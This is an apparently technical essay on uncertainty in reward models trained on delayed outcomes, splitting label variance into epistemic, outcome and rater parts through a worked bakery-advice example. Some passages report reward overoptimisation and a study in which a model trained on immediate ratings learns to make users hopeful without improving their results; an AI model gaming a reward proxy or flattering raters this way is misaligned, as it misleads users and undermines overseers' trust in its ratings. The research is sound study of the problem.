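# Epistemic uncertainty, outcome randomness and rater disagreement in reward models for long-term outcomes

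## Reward models trained on outcomes that arrive late

A reward model predicts how good an action or a response is. Developers train it on human judgments or measured outcomes. Given a question and a proposed answer, it returns one number, the reward. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to adapt language models to what people want. Paying people to score every answer produced during this training is infeasible, so the reward model scores them instead. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes the reward model as a proxy for human values.

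Most reward models score things that a reader can judge immediately, such as a summary or an answer to a question, but the value of much advice depends on what happens afterwards. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list delayed rewards among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. It may take weeks to learn from a user's behaviour whether a recommendation was good, and in online advertising or drug therapy it can take months. These systems also behave partly at random and are slow or expensive to run, so they produce few results.

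A small business owner might ask an AI assistant whether to open a second shop, raise prices or drop a product. The assistant makes a recommendation, and twelve months later the advice is judged on whether it helped the business. The reward model has to predict that judgment on the day the assistant gives the advice. A trial in Kenya came close to this setting. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers report that they recruited 640 small business owners, including car-wash operators and food sellers, and ran the trial from May to November 2023. Half of the owners could use WhatsApp to consult an adviser built on GPT-4, and they were free to ignore its ideas.

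### Fitting the model to labels

A label is what the reward model learns to predict. If the label is a number, such as a rating or a profit figure, the usual method is regression, which adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels, typically by minimizing the average squared difference.

Often the label is a comparison instead. A judge looks at two pieces of advice, A and B, for the same owner and reports which is better. To turn such reports into rewards, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

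P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then looks for the rewards under which the judgments in the data are most probable. That is the same as minimising this loss over n comparisons:

Loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The formula converts the gap of 1 into a probability of about 0.73 that a judge prefers A. If the judge does prefer A, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss; if the judge prefers B, it adds 1.31. If 73 out of 100 judgments favour A, the loss on them is lowest when the gap is about 1, so the trained gap reflects how often judges prefer one option to the other. Some versions, such as the one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), first divide the gap by a noise scale β. With β at 4, a gap of 1 gives a probability of only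 0.56. A large β therefore describes judgments that depend only weakly on real differences in quality.

The probabilities in this formula depend only on the gap between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. A reward of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, unlike a profit figure. A gap of 1 also doesn't explain why 27 judgments went the other way. B may have done better by luck in those cases, or those judges may have wanted something else from a business. The gap can be the same whether it rests on a handful of comparisons or on thousands. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, criticizes the standard procedure for yielding point predictions and neglecting the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

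### Training a policy against the model

The policy is the system that acts, in this case the assistant. Once a reward model exists, developers can improve the policy in two common ways. Best-of-N sampling draws N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO go further and change the policy itself, so that answers with high predicted reward become more probable. Aouad and colleagues write the common aim as a constrained problem:

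maximise the expected predicted reward, subject to KL(new policy ‖ starting policy) ≤ K

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy gives previously rare answers more often. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers uses about 5.9 units of the budget K, which limits how far optimisation may move the policy.

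Optimisation against a reward model needs a limit because the model is only a proxy for true quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) states that, in practice, optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score but does not always improve true quality. Overoptimisation means training a policy so hard against a reward model that the model's score rises while true quality falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

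In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, who would have cost too much. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking both scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Under best-of-N it followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. More training data improved gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A developer who waits a year for each label may well have fewer than that.

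Selection explains part of this. Suppose the predicted reward equals the true reward plus an independent error, with the true reward and the error both normally distributed with the same variance. If an answer scores two points above average, its true reward is on average only one point above average, because selecting high scores also selects positive errors. If three shops in the training data happened to prosper after heavy discounting, the reward model may overrate discounts, and the policy will recommend them to everybody. But Gao and colleagues point out that such errors only shrink the gain, and true reward would still rise with predicted reward. The fall in true reward that they observed requires a different error distribution or another mechanism. One plausible mechanism is that optimisation drives the policy towards unusual advice, on which the reward model had no data.

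Researchers have more recently studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the optimisation budget. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles log M and raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%. Their experiments, again with a large model in place of human judges, fit this rule closely. The rule is discouraging for outcomes that arrive late, because comparisons based on them accumulate slowly.

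### Which label, when the outcome is a year away

One candidate is a measured result, such as the shop's change in profit over the twelve months. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on another kind of measured result, real events in the news. The model states a probability p that an event will happen. Once the date has passed, the reward is log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not, so a forecast of 0.8 gets −0.22 if the event happened and −1.61 if it did not. The reward is computed directly from the outcome, without a learned reward model. The team, at the company Lightning Rod Labs, did not have to wait for outcomes, because they used 5,120 questions whose answers were already known, with horizons of days to several weeks, and hid from the model all text dated after the forecast.

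That shortcut only partly works for business advice. A model's forecast doesn't affect who wins an election, but a shop's results for the year depend on whether the owner took the advice. Old records therefore contain results only for advice that someone followed.

A measured outcome can also omit some effects of earlier decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated wholesale business in which a language model buys stock for 90 days and is graded once, at the end, on the change in the business's value. When stock runs out, the sales log doesn't record the shoppers who leave without buying. Restaurants and caterers with accounts react more slowly, but after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short, two-thirds of their order volume is gone. Profit up to day 90 would exclude later losses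 from these shortfalls, so the grade deducts a 28-day reserve for the customer demand they have destroyed. Anyone who measures a shop's profit at month twelve must also decide how far ahead to count later losses, because an owner who skips a year of maintenance looks good on that date.

People can correct for some of this by judging after the result is known. They read about what happened to the shop and weigh what its accounts omit, such as the owner's health or the jobs of two employees. The label then depends on who judges, and it still takes a year to arrive.

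The quickest way to label advice is to have a person rate it on the day it is given. The rater has to predict how the year will go and then judge how good that predicted outcome would be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "foresight" and uses "hindsight" for ratings made after the outcome is known. It models foresight as the person's utility averaged over their own beliefs about the world, which the advice has just shaped. A policy can therefore earn a higher reward by making people hopeful without improving their results.

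In a test on shopping advice, one version of a small language model, Llama-3-8B, learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another learned from ratings given after a simulated outcome. Larger language models gave these ratings, and the training method used the preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In a study with 200 online participants, users rated the first version 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and 2.65 afterwards. The second version was rated 3.69 before and 3.71 afterwards. True utility, which counted −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, averaged −0.16 for the first version and 0.43 for the second.

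Simulating the outcome avoids the wait but replaces the judge's forecast with a simulator's. Liang and colleagues accept this because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user. Their evidence is strong for shopping, where the buyer lacks facts that already exist at the time of sale, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. But much of how a shop's year will go is still undetermined when the assistant gives its advice, and how far the benefit extends to such cases remains an open question.

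### Why a predicted reward is uncertain

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about an action's expected reward that comes from lack of knowledge and that suitable further data could remove. For example, suppose the assistant suggests that a bakery sell bread by subscription, and only two bakeries in the training data ever tried it. The expected reward of this advice could be high or low, and records from fifty more bakeries would greatly reduce this uncertainty.

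Outcome randomness is the spread in what follows from the same action in the same known circumstances. Records of thousands of beach ice-cream stalls may fix the average result precisely, but one stall's result still depends on whether the summer is hot or wet. How much of the spread counts as randomness depends on which circumstances are known. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues) reports that in the Kenyan trial, high performers gained just over 15% from the assistant while low performers did about 8% worse. It attributes the difference to how owners selected and carried out the advice, because differences in the questions and advice did not explain it. If a reward model's input holds nothing about the owner, that difference is outcome randomness, but a good description of the owner makes part of it predictable.

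Rater disagreement is the spread in how different people judge the same action or outcome. For example, a restaurant follows advice to open seven days a week. Profit rises, but the owner no longer gets a Sunday off. Given the same facts, one judge calls the advice excellent and another calls it bad.

Much of the literature divides uncertainty into two categories, epistemic and aleatoric, where aleatoric means noise inherent in the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count ambiguity in human preferences as aleatoric, which puts rater disagreement, such as the quarrel over Sundays, in the same category as outcome randomness, such as the weather. Both widen the spread of labels, and both add to the total variance of a new label, along with epistemic uncertainty. But they require different responses when someone has to act on the estimate.

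### What the estimate is for

Exploration means trying out advice, or paying for labels, in order to learn. *RewardUQ* mentions both uses, choosing which comparisons to label and adding bonuses that steer a policy towards uncertain answers. Exploration needs an estimate of how much a new label would reduce epistemic uncertainty. Ten more beach stalls would add little to an average already based on thousands of records, however much the summers differ, while ten subscription bakeries would add a lot because there are few records of them. When results take a year to arrive, a badly chosen trial also takes a long time to correct.

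A pessimism penalty is an amount subtracted from a predicted reward because the prediction is uncertain. It guards against overoptimisation by discouraging the policy from choosing actions whose rewards are overestimated, so it should be based on how far the predicted average may be from the true one. Whether to penalise outcome randomness as well depends on whether the owner can absorb a bad outcome. A chain with forty stalls in different towns can rely on the average, but a family that has borrowed against its house may go out of business after one wet summer.

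Deferral means handing a decision or judgment to a human instead of acting on the model's own estimate. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that use uncertainty to choose between relying on what they already know, calling a tool and seeking human input. The choice to defer depends on what the human can add, not just on the size of the uncertainty. A consultant who has worked with subscription bakeries can fill a gap in the training data but cannot foresee the weather. Questions about the free Sundays are for the owner to answer.

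## Splitting the variance of a reward label into its sources

Suppose the owner of a seaside bakery asks an AI assistant how to grow the business. The assistant can recommend (A) running an ice-cream stall on the beach in summer, (B) opening on Sundays, (C) selling bread by subscription, or (D) switching to a cheaper flour supplier. The owner follows one recommendation, and a year later judges rate it on a scale where 0 means it made no difference and 1 means a clear improvement. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The numbers below are invented and represent the information a reward model might have on the day of the advice.

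| Advice | Estimated mean | Outcome variance | Rater variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: beach stall | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B: open on Sundays | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| C: bread by subscription | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| D: cheaper flour | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The total variance is the variance of a new label, the rating that a randomly chosen judge would give after the advice has been followed for a year. A system that reported only this total would treat A, B and C as equally uncertain, even though the variance comes mostly from outcome randomness for A, rater disagreement for B and epistemic uncertainty for C. Reporting only percentages can also mislead. Epistemic variance makes up two-thirds of D's total and only a tenth of A's, but the model's estimates of the two means are equally precise.

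### The three-way formula

The columns add up because of the law of total variance. Take any quantity y and sort its possible values into groups g. Then

Var(y) = E[Var(y | g)] + Var(E[y | g])

where E stands for an average and the bar means "within a group". In words, the total variance is the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group averages. If half of all labels average 0.2 and the other half average 1.0, the group averages contribute 0.16, however widely the labels spread within each half.

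Let y be a fresh label for one piece of advice, given the data so far and everything the model knows about the owner. Write θ for a complete hypothesis about how the advice leads to outcomes and how judges rate them. The data leave many hypotheses plausible, and each implies its own mean label. Grouping by hypothesis gives

epistemic variance = Var(E[y | θ])

plus the average variance under a single hypothesis. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, stop at this point and call the whole remainder aleatoric. For a label on a delayed outcome it is worth going further, because the label comes about in two steps: something happens to the bakery, and then somebody judges it.

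So group again, this time by the outcome z. The judges' average rating differs from one outcome to another, and its variance is the outcome randomness:

outcome randomness = E[Var(E[y | z, θ] | θ)]

The outer E averages over the plausible hypotheses. Labels that share both a hypothesis and an outcome can differ only because of the people who give them. Grouping these labels by rater j splits their variance into

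variance between raters = E[Var(E[y | j, z, θ] | z, θ)]

raters' own inconsistency = E[Var(y | j, z, θ)]

A rater's own inconsistency is the spread of the ratings that the same person would give to the same outcome on different days. Together with the variance between raters it makes up the rater column of the table. The full formula is therefore

Var(y) = outcome randomness + (variance between raters + own inconsistency) + epistemic variance

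*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) gives the same formula for ratings of a fixed item, without the outcome term, and counts both rater terms as aleatoric.

The order of grouping matters when the difference between judges' ratings depends on the outcome. Suppose Sunday opening is equally likely to lead to high profit and an exhausted owner, or to modest profit and a rested one. One judge scores these outcomes 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. If we group by outcome first, each outcome's average rating is 0.5, so outcome randomness is zero and the whole variance of 0.25 counts as rater disagreement. Grouping by judge first would count the 0.25 as outcome randomness instead, because each judge's average is also 0.5. Grouping by outcome first seems better here, because the two judges would still disagree if they knew the outcome.

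The formula's epistemic variance covers only uncertainty about the mean. If a developer thinks A's outcome variance is equally likely to be 0.40 or 1.20, the formula uses the average, 0.80, and the epistemic column leaves out the developer's uncertainty about which value is correct.

### The same split in entropy

Variance suits numerical ratings. When the label is a comparison, many papers measure uncertainty by entropy instead:

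H(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero for a certain label and log 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. It splits in a similar way:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The mutual information I(y; θ) is the average amount by which learning the correct hypothesis would reduce the entropy of the label. It is also the average amount that a label reveals about which hypothesis is correct. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, credit Gal with introducing this framework in 2016. They point out that the equation follows directly from the chain rule of entropy, so people dispute only whether "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are good names for expected entropy and mutual information.

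Consider a reward model that gives a 50% chance that judges will prefer A to B. If every plausible hypothesis gives 50%, expected entropy is 0.69 and mutual information is zero. If half the hypotheses give 90% and half give 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.69, but it now consists of 0.33 of expected entropy and 0.37 of mutual information. In variance, the same case splits 0.25 into 0.09 and 0.16. The chain rule also separates outcomes from raters:

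H(y) = I(y; θ) + I(y; z | θ) + I(y; j | z, θ) + H(y | j, z, θ)

From left to right, these are the contributions of missing knowledge, the outcome, differences between raters and each rater's own inconsistency.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines uncertainty as the loss that a predictor itself expects from its best prediction. Under squared error this is the variance, and under logarithmic loss, where the prediction is a whole distribution, it is the entropy. The two measures can differ on the same model. For example, a model might find two hypotheses equally plausible, one under which every label for some advice is exactly 0.5 and another under which labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both imply a mean of 0.5, so the epistemic variance is zero, but the mutual information is 0.69 because a single label would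 reveal which hypothesis is true. Someone who only needs the average can ignore this uncertainty without loss, but someone deciding whether the bakery can survive a bad year wants to resolve it. Alamri and colleagues attribute such disagreements to applying different losses to the same model, which seems right.

Their derivation splits the expected loss into the epistemic term, the aleatoric term and a bias, which the usual split omits. The bias measures how far the average prediction lies from the truth. A developer can compute the first two terms from the model alone, but computing the bias generally requires knowing the truth. The variances in a row of the table can therefore add up exactly even when the estimated mean is badly wrong.

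### Which data identify which part

One way to measure the parts is to compare pairs of labels for the same advice. Suppose A's rater variance of 0.10 consists of 0.06 between raters and 0.04 from their own inconsistency. For two independent draws from the same distribution, half the expected squared difference equals the variance. Different kinds of pairs then give:

| Two labels for A | Half the expected squared difference | Sources included |
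|---|---|---|
| Same outcome, same rater on two days | 0.04 | Own inconsistency |
| Same outcome, two raters | 0.10 | Own inconsistency, variance between raters |
| Two independent outcomes, two raters | 0.90 | Own inconsistency, variance between raters, outcome randomness |

Letting one more source vary at a time and subtracting the previous variance gives each source's contribution. Repeat ratings of one outcome by one rater have a variance of 0.04. Using several raters adds 0.06, the variance between raters, and including repeated outcomes of the same action adds 0.80, the variance from outcome randomness. The repeat ratings are valid only if the rater has forgotten the earlier score, and the repeated outcomes must come from owners who have the same description in the model.

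These differences don't include epistemic variance, because both labels share the same true mean, which cancels when one label is subtracted from the other. To learn how far the estimated mean may be from the true one, a developer needs to know how many relevant labels there are, how they were collected, and how well outcomes for one action predict outcomes for another. For a few actions, the developer can measure the error directly by withholding their labels from the model, collecting enough outcomes to estimate their means closely, and comparing those means with the model's predictions.

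The same variances determine how much a batch of new labels says about the mean. With K independent outcomes and R new raters for each,

sampling variance of the average = outcome variance / K + rater variance / (K × R)

With ten labels for A, the sampling variance is 0.80 + 0.10/10 = 0.81 if ten raters all judge the same outcome, and 0.80/10 + 0.10/10 = 0.09 if ten raters each judge a different outcome. The first design measures accurately how one stall did in one summer, but it gives little information about stalls in general.

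For B, the gap is much smaller. Ten raters on one outcome leave a sampling variance of 0.18, and ten outcomes with new raters leave 0.09 again. Using the same rater for every outcome would be a mistake with B. Suppose that 0.70 of its rater variance is between raters, and that each rater is equally generous or harsh about every outcome. If one rater scores all ten outcomes, the sampling variance is 0.01 + 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.72, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of that rater's personal view of working Sundays.

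Averaging ten outcomes divides their variance by ten only if the outcomes are independent, and stalls on the same coast have the same summer weather. If weather accounts for 0.50 of A's outcome variance and affects all stalls alike, averaging over ten stalls in one summer leaves a variance of 0.50 + 0.30/10 + 0.10/10 = 0.54 instead of 0.09. Even with independent outcomes, variances are harder to estimate than averages. For normally distributed results, a variance estimated from ten outcomes has a standard error of about 47%, so a developer might get an estimate as low as 0.4 or as high as 1.2 when the true variance is 0.80.

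With one label per action, none of the variance components can be identified from the labels alone. Each label is the sum of four unknowns (the true mean, the luck of the outcome, the rater's leaning and the rater's mood that day), and there is no second label for the same action to subtract from it. Labelling more actions doesn't help. A thousand beach stalls and a thousand Sunday openings, with one label each, could produce exactly the same pattern of ratings, with a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.90, even though chance explains most of the variance for the stalls and rater disagreement explains most of it for the openings.

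A reward model trained on such data may still estimate noise and epistemic uncertainty separately, but only by relying on an assumption, usually that similar actions have similar means. If neighbouring actions receive very different labels, the model attributes the difference to noise. That may be reasonable for two beach stalls, but it doesn't show how much of the noise comes from raters. Lail makes the related point that one label per pair of item and annotator isn't enough to separate real disagreement from an annotator's own noise. Only the sum of the two matters for Lail's purpose. A business assistant, however, needs to separate outcome noise (A) from rater noise (B), because adding judges helps with B but hardly at all with A.

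### When more data of the same kind does not help

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, gives the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the best hypothesis, which more data could in principle remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition can contradict the mutual-information measure.

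Young's example contains a hidden fact J, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two kinds of circumstance. In circumstance 0, labels are fair coin tosses regardless of J. In circumstance 1, the label always equals J. The model trains only on labels from circumstance 0 but has to predict a label in circumstance 1. The training labels carry no information about J, so the mutual information stays at log 2 however many are collected. The expected entropy, which is the aleatoric term, is zero because anyone who knew J would predict perfectly. All of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure. But it doesn't meet the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because more training data from circumstance 0 would not reduce it, although a single label from circumstance 1 would eliminate it.

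Something similar could easily happen with advice C. Suppose every bakery in the records sells only over the counter, and J is whether local customers would keep up a bread subscription. Records from another thousand such bakeries would leave J as uncertain as before, but one pilot subscription could settle it. If the assistant never recommends subscriptions, J can remain uncertain through years of use.

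The result also holds in less extreme versions. If labels in circumstance 1 match J only 90% of the time, the mutual information stays at 0.37 however much ordinary training data is added, while ten labels from circumstance 1 bring it below 0.01. Young also considers training data in which a small share of the records come from circumstance 1. Such data reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If one record in a thousand comes from circumstance 1, his bound implies that at least a quarter of the 0.37 remains after 780 records. A dataset with a few subscription bakeries can therefore be, in practice, no better at reducing this uncertainty than a dataset with none.

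New data can increase the epistemic term. Suppose you toss two fair coins and want to predict the second. Knowing the first doesn't help, so all of the uncertainty about the second is aleatoric relative to the first. If you then learn whether the coins match, the second is still a 50–50 guess, but knowing the first would now determine it, so the whole log 2 moves from expected entropy to mutual information. Young reports a milder case in a simulation, where the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 with two training points to 0.0145 with 32. More data cannot raise total entropy on average, so such a rise must come with at least as large a fall in expected entropy. The model hasn't become worse when this happens, so a falling epistemic term is not a reliable sign of learning.

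Young uses the same construction to warn that models can agree even when epistemic uncertainty remains. He trained eight small neural networks on it with the 90% version of the labels. Each network learned to predict 50%, the best prediction without knowing J, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.37. Agreement between models trained on counter-only bakeries would likewise be poor evidence that their predictions about subscriptions are accurate.

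Young concedes that few practitioners would defend the definition literally, and that most mean that *some* data could reduce epistemic uncertainty. He replies that their procedures still rely on the literal version, for instance when a system responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples of the usual kind. This criticism is sound, but it applies to a particular way of using the estimates. Defining epistemic uncertainty as what *suitable* further data could remove avoids the contradiction, as long as someone specifies which data are suitable. To do this, Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which more of the same data can remove, and a mechanism-reducible part, which requires data from a different source. For C, this distinction implies that the developer should run a pilot instead of buying another file of ordinary sales records.

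### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make a broader case against the division. They list seven schools of thought whose definitions conflict. In their opening example, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one under which a label is certainly 0 and one under which it is certainly 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it is defined by the number of hypotheses remaining. Other researchers define it by how far a case lies from the training data, which the example doesn't give enough information to calculate.

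For advice C, the corresponding case is a mean that is either 1.39 or −0.39 with equal probability, which gives the epistemic variance of 0.80. The owner who asks whether to sell subscriptions still doesn't know whether they will help or hurt, even though the learner has excluded every value in between, so a definition that reports almost no uncertainty would be a poor guide. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) takes a similarly pragmatic view. It describes both a belief concentrated on extreme hypotheses and a belief spread evenly over all hypotheses as having "very high epistemic uncertainty", and says it seldom matters which has more.

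The conflict over model bias is harder to dismiss. Suppose the true reward of a price change x is 1 − x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that small changes work well and large ones in either direction do not. If a developer fits a straight line with unlimited data, the best line is flat at 0.67, and the misfit leaves a variance of about 0.09. Kirchhof and colleagues note that one school calls this variance aleatoric because more data cannot reduce it. Another school says it cannot be aleatoric, since fitting a curve would remove it. Haußmann and colleagues take the second view and classify misfit as epistemic.

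Heiss and colleagues reply that the inconsistency vanishes once the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. That is a good answer when labels are plentiful. But when outcomes take a year to arrive, a developer may have a few hundred labels and good reason to keep the model simple, so some misfit will remain and an ordinary noise estimate will include it. Developers can detect this by comparing repeated outcomes of the same action. The misfit is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect their spread. If that spread is much smaller than the model's noise estimate, part of the estimated noise is the model's own error.

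Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and others (2024), in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Separating two estimates that correlate this closely achieves little in practice. This is strong evidence against the estimators tested but weaker evidence against the concepts, because an inaccurate method can mix up two different quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise attributes such entanglement to the inaccuracy of estimates based on finite data.

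### Adding local demand to the model

A good description of the owner can make part of the outcome randomness predictable, as with the Kenyan entrepreneurs, and so can a description of the place. In an example from Heiss and colleagues, adding location to price and floor area explains much of why one house sells within a month and a similar one does not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the general point that the analyst decides where to stop refining a model, and therefore what to count as irreducible.

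The same can happen to the beach stall. Suppose the records begin to include local demand, in the form of a note on whether each beach is busy or quiet. A busy beach brings more customers but also more rival stalls. Assume that half the beaches are busy, that one type averages 0.80 above the overall mean and the other 0.80 below it, and that nobody yet knows which is which. Before the variable was added, these differences contributed 0.64 to the outcome variance. Now the model knows that the bakery's beach is busy but not whether this is good or bad, so the 0.64 belongs to epistemic variance:

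| Advice A | Outcome variance | Rater variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach type unrecorded | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Beach type recorded, effect unknown | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Beach type recorded, effect known | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

As with the two coins, recording the variable leaves the total variance unchanged at first, but it allows further labels to reduce the uncertainty. A label from another busy beach would fall around either 1.40 or −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so two or three such labels should leave little doubt about which value is right.

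Adding an irrelevant variable can increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that A's epistemic variance of 0.10 rests on nine earlier labels, each with a noise variance of 0.90. If a developer adds the colour of the stall's awning and the model learns each colour separately, each of the two colours has only four or five labels, and the epistemic variance rises to about 0.20. Heiss and colleagues expect extra variables typically to increase epistemic uncertainty, although informative ones reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average. With few delayed labels, adding every available detail about the owner can therefore make the model's estimates worse.

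The variable must also be available when the assistant gives its advice. Next summer's weather will explain much of the stall's result, but it isn't known this spring. Records of past weather let the developer adjust old results to an average summer and estimate the mean more accurately, but they do not reduce the risk this owner faces.

Rater variance can become predictable in the same way. If the model's input includes the facts that the bakery's owner will be the judge and that she values her Sundays, much of B's 0.80 becomes uncertainty about what she wants.

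Haußmann and colleagues see one limit to this reclassification. A die roll is random only if the description leaves out the details of the throw, whereas in standard quantum mechanics no further detail would predict when an atom will decay. This distinction probably doesn't affect anything in a bakery's accounts. Commercially, it matters whether anyone can obtain the missing detail at a reasonable price.

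### When the answer arrives too late

Even data that would settle a question may not exist by the time the owner has to decide. Kirchhof and colleagues, borrowing an argument from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, argue that a chatbot's uncertainty is epistemic while it can still ask follow-up questions and becomes aleatoric when it stops. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines epistemic uncertainty as what experiments can reduce, so the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on which experiments are available. When outcomes are delayed, these are only the experiments that produce results before the decision.

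For C, a fresh label has a noise variance of 0.20, the sum of its outcome and rater variances. If beliefs and noise are both normally distributed, m independent new labels reduce its epistemic variance to

1 / (1/0.80 + m/0.20)

One label reduces the epistemic variance from 0.80 to 0.16, and ten reduce it to about 0.02. But a pilot that starts today takes twelve months to produce its label. If the owner must decide in three months, m is zero and the epistemic variance stays at 0.80. Cancellations in the first eight weeks might help a little, because they give some evidence of whether customers will stay, but they don't show how the year will end.

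The remaining 0.80 should still be described as epistemic uncertainty, not outcome randomness, even though it cannot be reduced before this decision. This owner's deadline has passed, but the assistant will advise other bakeries next year, and a pilot started now could inform all of them.

Drift also limits what labels can establish, because customers' habits change while the labels are maturing. Suppose the true mean for C shifts from one year to the next by a random amount with a variance of 0.20. Even if unlimited labels from last year established that year's mean exactly, they would leave a variance of 0.20 in the estimate of this year's mean. Haußmann and colleagues classify the uncertainty from such changes between training and use as epistemic, and observe that more data from the original setting does not remove it. They also warn that many methods do not report higher uncertainty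 after such a change, because their calibration assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution. A reward model could therefore report less uncertainty about subscriptions each year even though customers no longer behave as its labels describe.

### Fixing the terms of the split

A usable answer to these objections comes from *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, even though it argues for abandoning the aleatoric–epistemic view. Its proposal is to fix a loss function, a method that turns data into predictions, and a policy for collecting data. Together these determine how much uncertainty new data would remove on average:

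expected reduction from m new labels = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after m new labels

As m goes to infinity, the formula divides total uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part, without assuming anything about what is random in nature. The paper recommends focusing more on finite m, because nobody has infinite data. This advice suits delayed outcomes especially well, since a deadline limits m to the data that can arrive in time.

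This resolves most of the disputes. In Young's example, the answer depends on whether the data-collection policy includes circumstance 1. The choice of model determines whether misfit counts as reducible, and the choice of inputs determines whether local demand does. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful, particularly for choosing training data, as long as authors define them and say what they are using them for.

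The expected reduction is well defined but can be hard to estimate. In practice, a developer has to simulate the pilot's labels with the current model, whose predictions about subscriptions may be wrong for the same reason they are uncertain. This risk is greatest for actions with little data.

Two developers can also reach different answers without either making an error. Suppose both assign C an epistemic variance of 0.80 and must make a recommendation in fifteen months. One can arrange a pilot now and expect its label to remove 0.64 of the variance in time. The other can only buy more records from counter-only bakeries, and if those records contain no information about subscriptions, this developer can't remove any of the variance.

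## How chance in outcomes enters the training labels

Suppose a bakery takes advice A and opens a beach stall just before the hottest summer in years. Stalls like this one average 0.60, but the heat draws extra customers and raises this stall's result by 1.30. Twelve months later, a judge reads the accounts and rates the advice 1.90. The label doesn't show that most of this rating came from the weather, so the reward model is trained on all of it as evidence about beach stalls.

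With normal beliefs and noise, the estimate should move toward the observed outcome by a fraction of the gap equal to the epistemic share of the total variance. For A the share is 0.10 out of 1.00, so the estimate rises by 0.13, from 0.60 to 0.73. For C, bread subscriptions, the share is 0.80. If the true mean for C is 0.50 and the only pilot beats it by 0.45, one standard deviation of luck, the estimate rises to 0.86 and subscriptions become the assistant's top recommendation for everyone.

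Chance in outcomes averages out over many numerical labels, so it only slows learning. When the labels are comparisons, chance can also lead the reward model to rank the options in the wrong order, and more labels of the same kind don't correct this.

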